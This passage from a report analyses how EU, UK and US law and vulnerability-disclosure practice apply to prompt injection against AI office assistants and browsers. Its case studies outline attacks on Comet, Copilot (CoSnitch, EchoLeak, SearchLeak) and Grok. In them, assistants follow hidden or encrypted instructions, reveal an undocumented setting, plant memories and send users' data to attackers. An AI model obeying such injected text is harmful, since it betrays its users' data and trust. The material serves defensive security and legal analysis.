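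The same assistant with the same flaw could therefore be covered as a desktop program but exempt in a browser tab. Products like OpenAI's Atlas browser and Anthropic's Chrome extension are easier to classify because users install them. Larger cloud companies outside the Act still have duties under EU Directive 2022/2555, but those duties relate more to how a company manages its security risks than to what a particular product must withstand.

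### What manufacturers must do from December 2027

The main duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess each product's security risks, design the product to address them, and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. The detailed requirements in Annex I include secure default settings, a limited attack surface, and measures that reduce the harm when an attack succeeds.

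Manufacturers must also keep testing. According to Orrick, manufacturers should review whether new threats require new tests under the guidance, and mechanically repeating the same tests is not enough. This suits prompt injection well, because a provider that kept rerunning old attacks, such as those in Anthropic's November 2025 test, would be reassured without good reason.

Products already on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from these duties until the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Adding an AI feature may end the exemption. According to the law's recitals, new features typically give attackers more to attack; for example, a new input element needs its inputs checked. An assistant that reads email from strangers is a much bigger addition than an input element. A company that adds one to an old email program in 2028 should expect to carry out a new security assessment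 of the program.

Manufacturers may release unfinished versions for testing, but only for as long as the test requires and after a risk assessment. This exception could cover a pilot like Anthropic's, but probably not a "preview" that stays on sale for years.

According to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the Italian software company noze, a breach of the Act's essential requirements can cost up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can also have a dangerous product withdrawn or recalled. The Act doesn't give the accounting firm's client her own claim for damages, but consumer organisations will be able to bring collective actions over breaches.

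### Is prompt injection a "known exploitable vulnerability"?

Annex I of the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". If this phrase covered prompt injection in general, nobody could lawfully sell an installed assistant that reads email from outside senders.

There is a fairly strong literal argument that prompt injection is a known exploitable vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act treats a vulnerability as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively in practical conditions, and researchers have repeatedly done so with prompt injection against products on the market. The weakness is also well known. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) lists several ways a manufacturer can learn of a vulnerability: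 a public database, a researcher's private report, its own tests or prominent press coverage. Large providers have learned about prompt injection in all these ways.

The opposite argument rests on the surrounding wording, which applies the requirement "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment. In the draft, the Commission calls it a risk-based obligation and leaves the manufacturer to decide whether the product can be released securely, given how severe and how exploitable the vulnerability is. The public databases also list particular flaws. CVE-2025-32711 refers to one way of getting data out of Copilot, while prompt injection as such appears in a separate catalogue of types of weakness.

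The second reading seems better, because EU legislators are unlikely to have banned a whole category of software through a phrase that reads like a rule against shipping unpatched products. Under that reading, providers must still treat the general weakness as a risk and reduce it to an appropriate level. Orrick reports that the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functionality or intended purpose if the available measures can't do this. For an inbox assistant, that could mean removing an exit channel or not launching the feature.

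A provider is clearly in breach if it knows that its link filter misses one notation, as Microsoft's did in EchoLeak, and releases a new version without fixing it. A launch would also be hard to defend if the provider's red team can get the assistant to email files to strangers in 1.4% of attempts, because the provider knows that route and could close it with ordinary code. A provider can probably launch if it has closed every route it could find for data to leak out and knows only that some wordings can still distort a summary.

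The Act also treats costs differently from negligence law. In the invented Hand formula example, $2.5 million of lost convenience was enough to make a block on outside email unreasonable. Under the guidance, a company's costs, commercial strategy and tolerance for risk do not by themselves show that it has dealt with a risk adequately. SCHUTZWERK adds that a vague disclaimer can't pass an unresolved design problem on to the customer. Advising users to avoid broad requests would therefore not replace a missing safeguard. A provider could still argue that sending email is part of the product's intended purpose, so usefulness matters to the assessment, but its monetary value isn't simply weighed against that of the harm.

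Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from looking for problems also carries less weight here, because a provider that avoids testing to stay unaware of a vulnerability breaches the duty to test.

### The 24-hour reporting clock

The reporting duties cover actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and later a final report. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other mitigating measure is available for an exploited vulnerability, and within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

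If a provider establishes at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals are using a flaw like EchoLeak, the warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the fix is ready the following Monday, the final report is due two weeks later. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The reporting deadline starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of active exploitation, which Jones Day explains as being reasonably certain of it after an initial assessment. A researcher's demonstration does not meet that test. According to SCHUTZWERK, Germany's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that a published exploit is not enough without observed exploitation. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak have no known victims, so the provider would not have had to report any of them as actively exploited.

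This makes the duty depend heavily on what the provider can see. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention it, and a provider with poor logs may never reach reasonable certainty about such an attack. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) points out that the official reporting platform doesn't record when the manufacturer became aware, so the manufacturer has to prove the date and time from its own records. Annex I will require products to record security-relevant activity, but only from December 2027.

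A narrow reading of "vulnerability" favours the provider this time. If a criminal succeeds with only a persuasive email and no identifiable bug, the provider might argue that nobody exploited a vulnerability. The theft could still be a severe incident, which under Article 14 of the Act includes an incident that harms the product's ability to protect sensitive data.

The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The accounting firm would therefore hear about the attack, but its client, who is not a user, would have to learn of it some other way.

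### Product liability: software, defects and hackers

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets victims claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They must show that the product was defective, that they suffered a type of damage the Directive covers, and that the defect caused it. EU member states must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026.

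The rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", but the old directive of 1985 covers only products marketed before that date, so neither set of rules would have covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction of 7 May 2026 closed this gap. Assistants launched before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules, although a substantially modified version would probably count as a new product.

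The Directive expressly counts software as a product. Recital 13 treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers and includes software used through the cloud, so the Directive covers a web-only assistant that falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. A company that sells a product under its own name is also a manufacturer. The email company would therefore be responsible for the whole assistant even if it licensed the model, and the model developer could also be liable if the model was defective.

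A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, how other products might affect it, and the cybersecurity requirements that apply to it. What people are entitled to expect can be more or less than what they actually expect. A court may well find that users are entitled to an assistant that doesn't delete their family photographs because of a stranger's email, though it seems unlikely to find them entitled to one that no text can ever mislead.

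The fact that the three other assistants resisted the invisible characters that worked on Gemini would be useful evidence against Google, but a better competing product is not enough by itself to prove a defect.

Several rules make the claimant's case easier than it would be in negligence:

- The court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence once her claim is plausible. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
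- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. From December 2027, breaches of the Cyber Resilience Act could count under the first of these.
- If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect is likely.
- A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the provider's liability. The argument that a criminal caused the harm, which is a reasonable defence in negligence, mostly disappears.

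The provider can rebut the presumptions. It can also argue that obeying a well-disguised injection is not an *obvious* malfunction, because the assistant handled the text as it normally does. Claimants would reply that the result makes the malfunction obvious, for example when a user asks for a summary and the assistant deletes a folder of photographs.

### The defence that nobody could have known

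A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art or development risk defence, and member states may exclude it.

The defence applies only to defects that could not have been discovered. Researchers have described indirect injection in detail since February 2023, so a provider can hardly claim that the weakness was undiscoverable. Being unable to remove the weakness is not enough for the defence to apply. For software that the manufacturer still controls, the relevant knowledge also includes what emerges after launch, so a provider that runs its assistant on its own servers has to keep up with research for as long as it offers the product.

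In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court dealt with a similar problem under the old directive. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. The judge held that the blood was defective and that the authority could not use the defence once the risk was known, even if it had no way to avoid it. He also thought that whether the infection was avoidable was irrelevant to whether the blood was defective.

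If courts took the same approach to assistants, the argument that nobody can fix prompt injection would be almost no defence to a product liability claim. But in later cases about hip implants, *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), English judges were more willing to consider whether a safer product was possible. The blood case also depended partly on the public not knowing about the risk. Providers now publish warnings about prompt injection, and a court might find that these lower the level of safety people are entitled to expect.

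It is doubtful how far a warning should reduce what a provider owes its users. Many people who connect an AI assistant to their mailbox have probably never read such a warning. A warning also cannot sensibly excuse a leak or deletion that the provider could have prevented with ordinary code.

### Leaked data is not on the list

The Directive's main limit is that it compensates only individuals, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the "destruction or corruption" of data not used for professional purposes.

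An attacker who copies the client's tax documents leaves the originals intact in the accounting firm's folder, so no data is destroyed. The Directive's recitals distinguish destruction from leaks and leave compensation for leaks to data protection law. The client also cannot recover what she spends on guarding against identity theft, because the Directive covers financial losses only when they result from one of the listed types of damage. She might recover if the leak caused a diagnosed psychiatric illness.

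The result is different if the injection deletes files. A user whose own assistant deletes his family photographs has a claim, provided the loss caused real damage and he could not simply restore a backup. The accounting firm has no claim because it is a company. Its client probably has no claim for her deleted tax records either, since the firm was using them for its professional work.

The law therefore protects users better against attacks that destroy data than against attacks that steal it. Nearly all the demonstrations against office assistants have aimed to steal data, and for those attacks the Directive adds little, however favourable its rules on proof.

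A provider can't use its terms to exclude this liability towards an injured person. The injured person generally has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity.

### The AI Act: recruiters yes, inboxes no

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, comes closer to describing prompt injection than any other EU rule. It requires certain AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It mentions, among other attacks, inputs designed to make a model err and attacks on confidentiality. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, it requires protection appropriate to the risk rather than immunity to attack.

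But Article 15 binds only providers of "high-risk" systems, chiefly those for uses listed in an annex, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. A general inbox assistant is not on the list. The model in David C's example, which scores job applications, would normally be high-risk, so its provider would need a defence against hidden text in a CV. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to a business that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, so an accounting firm that sets its inbox assistant to rank applicants could take on those duties.

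Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The EU AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, like those behind most assistants. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. An email company could reasonably expect this to include how well the model resists injection, which would help where the developer publishes no score for it. Article 55 also requires developers of the most powerful models to test them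 with adversarial attacks, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Systemic risks are those that could affect the EU market as a whole, so one leaked mailbox wouldn't qualify, though an injection that spread through millions of assistants might.

The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but abandoned it in 2025. A rejected job applicant whose rival cheated with hidden text would also get little help from the Product Liability Directive, which does not list a lost interview as a type of damage.

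### GDPR Article 32 and the client's claim

The client whose tax documents were stolen has her best statutory claim under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR applies whenever an assistant processes information about identifiable people, whether in the cloud or on a laptop, and regardless of the system's risk category.

Article 32 binds both the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the "processor", which handles it on the controller's behalf. Here the accounting firm is the controller and the email provider is normally its processor. Both must take technical and organisational measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing and the likely harm to people. They must also regularly test whether the measures work.

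Article 32 of the GDPR explicitly lists cost as a factor, so it resembles the Hand formula more than the Cyber Resilience Act does. "State of the art" also works differently here than in product liability. It refers to the protection currently available, so the standard rises as new safeguards appear. A provider that relied only on a filter in 2023 might have met the standard. That choice is much harder to justify for a mailbox full of tax documents now that results on adaptive attacks have been published and there are designs that limit what an assistant can do after a successful injection.

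In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered an attack in which hackers took data on millions of people from the Bulgarian tax authority and put it online. The Court held that a successful attack does not prove that the security measures were inadequate, which helps providers whose assistant fails to stop a new injection attack. But the controller has to prove that the measures were appropriate, and it can't escape liability merely because criminals carried out the attack. The Court also held that a well-founded fear that someone will misuse the data can itself count as damage.

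That last point removes most of the difficulties the client would face in a negligence claim. She does not need a contract or a physical injury, and she can claim for distress as well as financial loss. She must prove that the fear is real, and European courts often award small sums for it. She can sue the firm, and also the provider if it broke its own duties as a processor. Either avoids liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event.

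The provider must tell the firm about the breach without undue delay. The firm must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If the risk to the client is high, the firm must normally notify her too. She would not receive a notice under the Cyber Resilience Act.

Fines under Article 32 can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, even if nobody was harmed. In March 2025 the UK's Information Commissioner fined a processor for the first time. Applying the British version of the law, it fined the software supplier Advanced £3.07 million after a ransomware attack that exposed health service data.

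### The UK code and ETSI TS 104 223

The UK has no equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act for AI assistants. In January 2025 its government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April and has since developed it into a European Standard, EN 304 223.

The code lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software. Its 13 principles cover the whole life of a system. Under these principles, developers and operators of AI systems should, among other things, model threats, give a system only the permissions its function requires, test it before release and log its behaviour.

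Under one provision, a developer that identifies a threat it can't resolve must tell the system's operators, so that they can plan for it, and the operators must tell the users. No other text discussed here states this duty as plainly. In the example, the email provider would have to explain to the accounting firm what injection could do with the assistant's access to client folders, and a general warning that AI makes mistakes would not be enough.

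In the specification, "must" binds only companies that claim to follow it. Nobody can be fined for ignoring the specification, and it gives victims no legal claim. It matters in practice when contracts require it or courts use it as evidence of what a careful provider does. It may also help careful providers because, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, the Cyber Resilience Act still had no official standard in July 2026 that would let a manufacturer presume its product complies.

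### The US Federal Trade Commission

The US has no general federal law on software security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) partly fills this gap by enforcing Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits most companies from engaging in unfair or deceptive commercial practices.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. A zero-click attack closely fits the requirement that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, since the user does nothing wrong and sees nothing suspicious.

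The FTC's 2011 case against Ceridian, a payroll company, closely resembles the accounting firm's situation. Ceridian sold its service to small businesses, and a hacker used SQL injection to reach the personal data of about 28,000 of their employees, who had never chosen Ceridian. The FTC alleged that Ceridian had acted unfairly by ignoring a well-known type of attack that had cheap defences, and deceptively by advertising better security than it provided. Ceridian settled and agreed to a security programme with independent audits for 20 years.

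Unlike SQL injection, prompt injection has no complete fix. The FTC would therefore have a stronger complaint if it cited a missing block on outgoing mail or an unguarded image address rather than the model's susceptibility to injection. It could more easily bring a deception case, for example against an email company that advertised its assistant with the 99.99% score for direct attacks.

Hackers broke into a hotel chain's systems three times and took payment data from more than 600,000 customers. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the chain argued that the FTC had no authority over data security and had never told companies what the law required. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments and described the unfairness test as a cost-benefit comparison much like Judge Hand's. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court struck down an FTC order that required "reasonable" security because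 the company couldn't tell what it had to do. An order to resist prompt injection might fail for the same reason, but an order to block particular ways of sending data out would not.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It obtains an order, and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company later breaks that order. Victims cannot sue under Section 5.

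### EchoLeak under each regime

EchoLeak had no known victims when Microsoft finished fixing it in May 2025. Most of the rules above came into force later, so the table shows how they would apply if all were fully in force. The fourth column covers a hypothetical case in which a criminal finds the flaw first and copies the client's tax documents.

| Regime | Does it cover the assistant? | No victims | Client's documents stolen | Penalty or remedy |
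|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, if it is part of an installed program. Usually not if it is web-only | No report of active exploitation due. The provider must repair the flaw and can't release a new product that contains it | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness, and notice to affected users | Up to €15m or 2.5% of turnover, withdrawal of the product |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes, including in the cloud | No claim | No claim for the leak itself. Possible claim for diagnosed psychological harm | Compensation without proof of fault |
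| AI Act | Article 15 does not apply to a general office assistant. The model's developer has separate duties | Little effect | Little effect | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover where a duty applies |
| GDPR | Yes, for personal data | The regulator can still examine whether the security was appropriate | Notice to the authority within 72 hours, and a claim against the firm or the provider | Up to €10m or 2% of turnover under Article 32, compensation including for distress |
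| UK code and ETSI TS 104 223 | Yes, but voluntary | The provider should tell business customers about the remaining risk | Evidence of what a careful provider would have done | None directly |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Yes, for US consumers | Possible case over misleading security claims or likely injury | Stronger unfairness case, similar to Ceridian | An order with long-term audits, then penalties for breaking it |

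## Receiving, fixing and publishing vulnerability reports

Researchers found nearly all the known flaws in office assistants before any known criminal did, so the EU's 24-hour reporting deadline would not have applied to those flaws. Their handling depended on coordinated disclosure, a custom in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes it after a fix or an agreed time. The custom developed around ordinary software bugs and works less well for prompt injection.

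### From report to publication

1. The finder sends the vendor a report, usually with instructions for repeating the attack and a harmless demonstration.
2. The vendor triages it. Staff try to repeat the attack, check whether the company's rules cover it and estimate how serious it is.
3. The vendor fixes the flaw, and ideally the finder tests the fix.
4. The vendor publishes an advisory with a CVE, the public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
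5. The finder publishes the details.

Researchers who report flaws and the vendors who must fix them mostly argue about time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. Those extra days aren't needed for an assistant that runs on the provider's servers, because a fix reaches every user at once.

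### Where injection causes trouble

A triager can usually reproduce an ordinary bug every time, but a prompt injection may succeed only once in five attempts. A triager who tries such an attack three times has a 51% chance of seeing it fail each time, and may close the report. Researchers can guard against this by sending a recording, the number of attempts and successes, and the date of the test, since the provider may have changed the model in the meantime.

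Testing a fix is harder still. If a fix cuts an attack's success rate from 20% to 1% and the vendor then tries the attack 20 times, there is an 82% chance that every attempt fails, and the vendor could wrongly conclude that it has fixed the vulnerability. The attack may also fail only because a filter now matches the finder's exact wording.

Customers can't check whether the provider of a cloud assistant has fixed a vulnerability. They can look up the version number of a program on a laptop, but a cloud assistant may change with no visible sign, and the provider could accidentally undo a fix without customers noticing.

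A CVE refers to a flaw in a particular product, but an injection technique may work on several vendors' assistants. Nobody is clearly responsible for telling all of them, and the vendor that received the first report has little reason to warn its competitors.

### Brave's report on Comet

In *Agentic Browser Security* (2025), Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of the browser company Brave describe their July 2025 test of Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant from the AI company Perplexity. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, Comet gave the model part of the page without separating it from the user's request. The researchers hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. Following them, Comet's assistant looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code as a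 reply on Reddit. Anyone who read the reply could have taken over the account.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity issued a fix within two days, but Brave tested it and found it incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice that it would publish, and on 13 August its tests suggested that the flaw was gone. Brave published on 20 August, then added a note that further tests had shown the flaw was still not fully fixed and that it had reported the problem again.

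Perplexity acted much faster than Microsoft did in any of the Copilot cases, and Brave followed the usual steps. Brave still published the flaw before it was fixed, because both companies had taken a few failed attacks as proof that it was. Brave sells a competing browser and had an interest in the result, but its repeated testing also helped Perplexity.

### What bug-bounty programmes accept

Many vendors pay researchers for reports through bug-bounty programmes, whose rules determine which attacks are worth a researcher's time. Most large AI developers reject reports of a user getting a model to say something forbidden, but accept reports of an outsider using injected text to harm someone else.

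OpenAI excluded model safety problems from the security bounty it opened in 2023, saying they are not individual bugs that can be fixed directly. In March 2026 it added a separate safety bounty that covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent or leaks the user's data. To qualify, an attack must work at least half the time. This spares reviewers from investigating results they can't reproduce, but it excludes less reliable attacks that criminals would still send to many firms at once.

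Google's October 2025 AI bounty rules cover indirect injections that cause unauthorised actions or leak data, but exclude jailbreaks and direct injections. Google says it excludes them because fixing harmful content requires studying many reports over time, and users can send those reports from inside the product.

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a technique that stole data from Grok and also got Google's Gemini to explain how to build an incendiary weapon. Adversa AI told xAI but not Google, because Google's programme doesn't cover jailbreaks. Classifying the Gemini result as a jailbreak seems right. Adversa AI's lead researcher, Rony Utevsky, explained in The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* that the data theft doesn't work on Gemini because its Python environment can't reach outside websites. But a single new feature could change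 that, so Google would benefit from hearing about such techniques even if it paid nothing for them.

Anthropic has been less clear about which injection reports it accepts. It refused the report about the malicious calendar entry but accepted reports of injection flaws in three of its own extensions. In October 2025 Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could make Claude send a user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic first closed the report as out of scope, then told him that it accepts reports of data theft and should not have closed his.

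| Company | Accepts | Refuses | Reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Injection that exposes another user's data or acts on that user's behalf | Attacks that affect only the attacker's own session, and false or offensive answers | Nobody else's security is at stake |
| Google | Indirect injection that leaks data or causes unauthorised actions | Jailbreaks and direct injection. It also declined the report on invisible characters | Content problems need a different process. It called the invisible characters social engineering |
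| OpenAI | Third-party text that hijacks an agent at least half the time | General jailbreaks | Not separate bugs that it can fix one by one |
| Anthropic | Data theft, and flaws in its own extensions | Harm that depends on permissions the user gave an extension | The user chose the risk |
| xAI | Unclear. It acknowledged the report on Grok | Unclear | None given |

A security programme can reasonably refuse jailbreak reports, as long as the company deals with them elsewhere. It is harder to defend refusing a report because the user granted a permission, since users normally have to grant permissions before an assistant is useful.

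### CoSnitch: eight months to a fix

The security firm Varonis gave the name CoSnitch to three flaws in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Varonis had already found a related flaw, Reprompt, in the same product. According to Particle's *Microsoft Fixes 'Reprompt' Flaw That Enabled One-Click Data Theft From Copilot Personal*, Varonis reported Reprompt on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. Both attacks used a link whose address contained a question for Copilot.

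Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how researchers found the newer flaw by questioning Copilot. They asked how a link could run the question it contained without the user pressing Enter. Copilot said this was impossible and gave reasons, and they turned each reason into another question. Copilot eventually named an undocumented setting, "autorun", and listed the protections that had disabled it. The researchers added the setting to a link, and the question ran by itself.

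After one click, Copilot could search the victim's connected services, such as Gmail or Google Drive. It put the results into a web address and fetched that address as if to summarise the page, which sent the data to the attacker. This continued even if the victim closed the tab. In a separate attack, hidden text on a page that Copilot summarised added instructions to the user's stored memory, where they remained after a password change.

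Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025. Xakep's *Уязвимости в Microsoft Copilot позволяли извлекать данные из подключенных приложений* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine, dates the first protective measures to February 2026. famesystems, an IT company, mentions a quiet partial fix that month. The full fix came on 18 August, when Microsoft published CVE-2026-24301 and Varonis published its findings. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved the identifier on 21 January. Vendors often reserve identifiers in batches, so the date doesn't prove that Microsoft had confirmed the flaw by then.

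Neither company has explained which parts the February measures covered or why the rest took six more months. Disabling one setting in a link looks like a small job, but restricting which addresses Copilot may fetch would be much harder because people ask it to summarise web pages. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* speculates that Microsoft simply told Copilot not to explain its guardrails. That alone would be a poor fix, because anyone who already knew the setting could keep using it.

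Varonis found no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch, and Microsoft marked it as not exploited. Microsoft's advisory credits Lior Adar of Varonis, Spandan Pokhrel, and Anshuman Goel of Microsoft. If they found the flaw separately, as the credits suggest, a criminal could also have found it during those eight months.

### The encrypted attack on Grok

Adversa AI's attack on Grok starts when a user asks Grok to summarize a web page. The page contains encrypted text, the means to decrypt it, and an instruction to do so in Grok's Python environment. A filter that scans the page can't read the text without running the decryption itself. After decryption, Grok receives the text as the output of its own program. Adversa AI found that Grok trusts such output more than text from a web page.

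Following the hidden instructions, Grok creates a second "decryption key" from the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt in the conversation. It then opens a web address containing this fake key, and the attacker's server records the key. The user sees no warning and does not approve any of these steps.

Researchers had known about the general weakness since at least 2024, when Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* showed that a stranger's PDF could control Grok's answers. It also noted that xAI had begun adding the user's name and region to Grok's prompt, which let an injection target particular people. The 2026 attack steals the same kind of information.

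Adversa AI reported the attack on 3 June 2026, directly to xAI and through its bounty programme on HackerOne. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa AI wrote again on 4 and 10 August and got no reply. The attack still worked on 19 August, and the next day Adversa AI published a description of it without the working text. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, did not respond to The Register.

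Arntz (2026) reported on 25 August, in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, that xAI had still not acted. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* lists no CVE, no confirmed fix and no known victims. xAI does not appear to have announced a fix since.

xAI could stop this theft without learning to recognise encrypted text. Adversa AI recommends checks in the software around the model, such as asking the user before the assistant contacts a new address and showing the full address. A user who saw her own prompts in it would have a good reason to refuse.

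### Scoring severity: SearchLeak

An advisory normally includes a score from 0 to 10 under CVSS, a standard scoring system. For SearchLeak, the one-click attack on Copilot's enterprise search, Microsoft published a score of 6.5 and labelled the flaw "Critical". The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) attributes the difference to the database's assumption that the victim did not have to do anything.

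For a flaw like this one, CVSS adds an impact figure to an exploitability figure and rounds up to one decimal place. Both sides agreed on the impact, 3.60, for a serious loss of confidential data with no damage to the data and no outage. Exploitability is a product of several factors, one of which is 0.85 if the victim does nothing and 0.62 if the victim has to act. The result is 3.89 or 2.84:

- no action by the victim: 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, which becomes 7.5
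- a click by the victim: 3.60 + 2.84 = 6.44, which becomes 6.5

The victim has to click, so Microsoft's 6.5 is the correct score. The dates suggest that the database's analysts got it wrong because they were relying on Microsoft's brief description. Microsoft submitted it on 4 June 2026, and the analysts added their score on 8 June, a week before Varonis explained the attack in public. Vendors don't always choose the lower number, since Microsoft's score for EchoLeak was higher than the database's.

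"Critical" comes from Microsoft's own severity scale, which it applies separately from CVSS. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) shows the same label on Rehberger's Copilot flaw, which had a CVSS score of only 5.3 because Microsoft considered the attack difficult to carry out. The label probably appears so often because Microsoft said in June 2024 that it would publish CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install. Less serious cloud flaws may get no public entry, so readers of these advisories mostly see critical ones.

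CoSnitch also requires one click and steals data, but Microsoft scored it 8.8 because the company rated the possible damage to data and to the service's availability as high. The data rating makes sense because an attacker could change Copilot's memory, but Varonis describes no outage, so the availability rating is puzzling. Without that rating, the score would be 8.1.

A score like this can help a vendor decide what to fix first, but it is much less useful to an accounting firm that needs to know whether an attacker could have read its client folders. The US agency CISA's separate assessment, listed with Microsoft's score, usefully adds that there was no known exploitation of SearchLeak, that the attack is hard to automate, and that its impact is partial. It still doesn't specify which data an attacker could have reached.

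### Publishing an unfixed flaw

Adversa AI published its findings while Grok was still vulnerable. The best argument for doing this is that users can then protect themselves. Grok users could avoid asking for summaries of unfamiliar pages, or ask for them in a new conversation, where an attacker would find few earlier prompts to steal. Criminals may also find a flaw on their own, and if the vendor doesn't reply to a report, the researchers who sent it have no reason to expect that waiting longer will help.

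Publication also puts pressure on the vendor. Cline acted on Adnan Khan's report only once he had published it.

The Cline case also illustrates the argument against publishing before a fix, since the break-in came eight days after Khan's post. It isn't clear that the intruder learned anything from the post, but a public description of an open hole carries that risk. The risk is greater for injection than for many ordinary bugs, since an attacker who knows the idea can write the text himself. Adversa AI withheld the exact wording of its attack, but it named the encryption method and described the fake key, which is probably enough for a skilled attacker to start from.

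Deadlines can also produce bad fixes. A vendor with a week left may block the reported wording and announce a fix without closing the underlying vulnerability. The people who report flaws have their own interests too. Adversa AI's post advertises the company's product, and researchers get more attention for an unfixed flaw.

| Flaw | Reported | Published | Time between | State at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
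| EchoLeak | January 2025 | 11 June 2025 | About 5 months | Fixed |
| Comet | 25 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 26 days | Apparently fixed, but still open |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months | Fixed |
| Cline | 1 January 2026 | 9 February 2026 | 39 days | Open |
| Grok | 3 June 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 78 days | Open |
| ReLeak | From 29 July 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 127 days from the first report | Fixed |

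A strict 90-day rule would have made CoSnitch and ReLeak public before Microsoft had finished fixing them. It seems sensible to give extra time to a vendor that answers, explains the delay and limits the danger in the meantime, and much less time to one that stops replying. On that basis, Adversa AI's decision to publish early was reasonable, although it might have done better to wait the 12 days left before the usual deadline and tell xAI the publication date, as Brave did with Perplexity.

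### After a silent fix

Microsoft told users in its CoSnitch advisory that it had fully mitigated the flaw and that they didn't need to do anything. That was true of the software, but the fix alone would not remove a memory that an attacker had already planted, and Microsoft didn't say in the advisory whether it had deleted any. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* gave users better advice, which was to check Copilot's memory regularly and delete anything suspicious.

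A useful notice would tell customers:

- which products and plans had the flaw
- between which dates an attack could have worked, including any period with only a partial fix
- what data an attacker could have reached, and what the assistant could have done
- whether the provider searched its records for attacks, how far back, and what those records would have missed
- whether customers have anything to clean up
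- whether the fix closes the route or only makes the attack less likely

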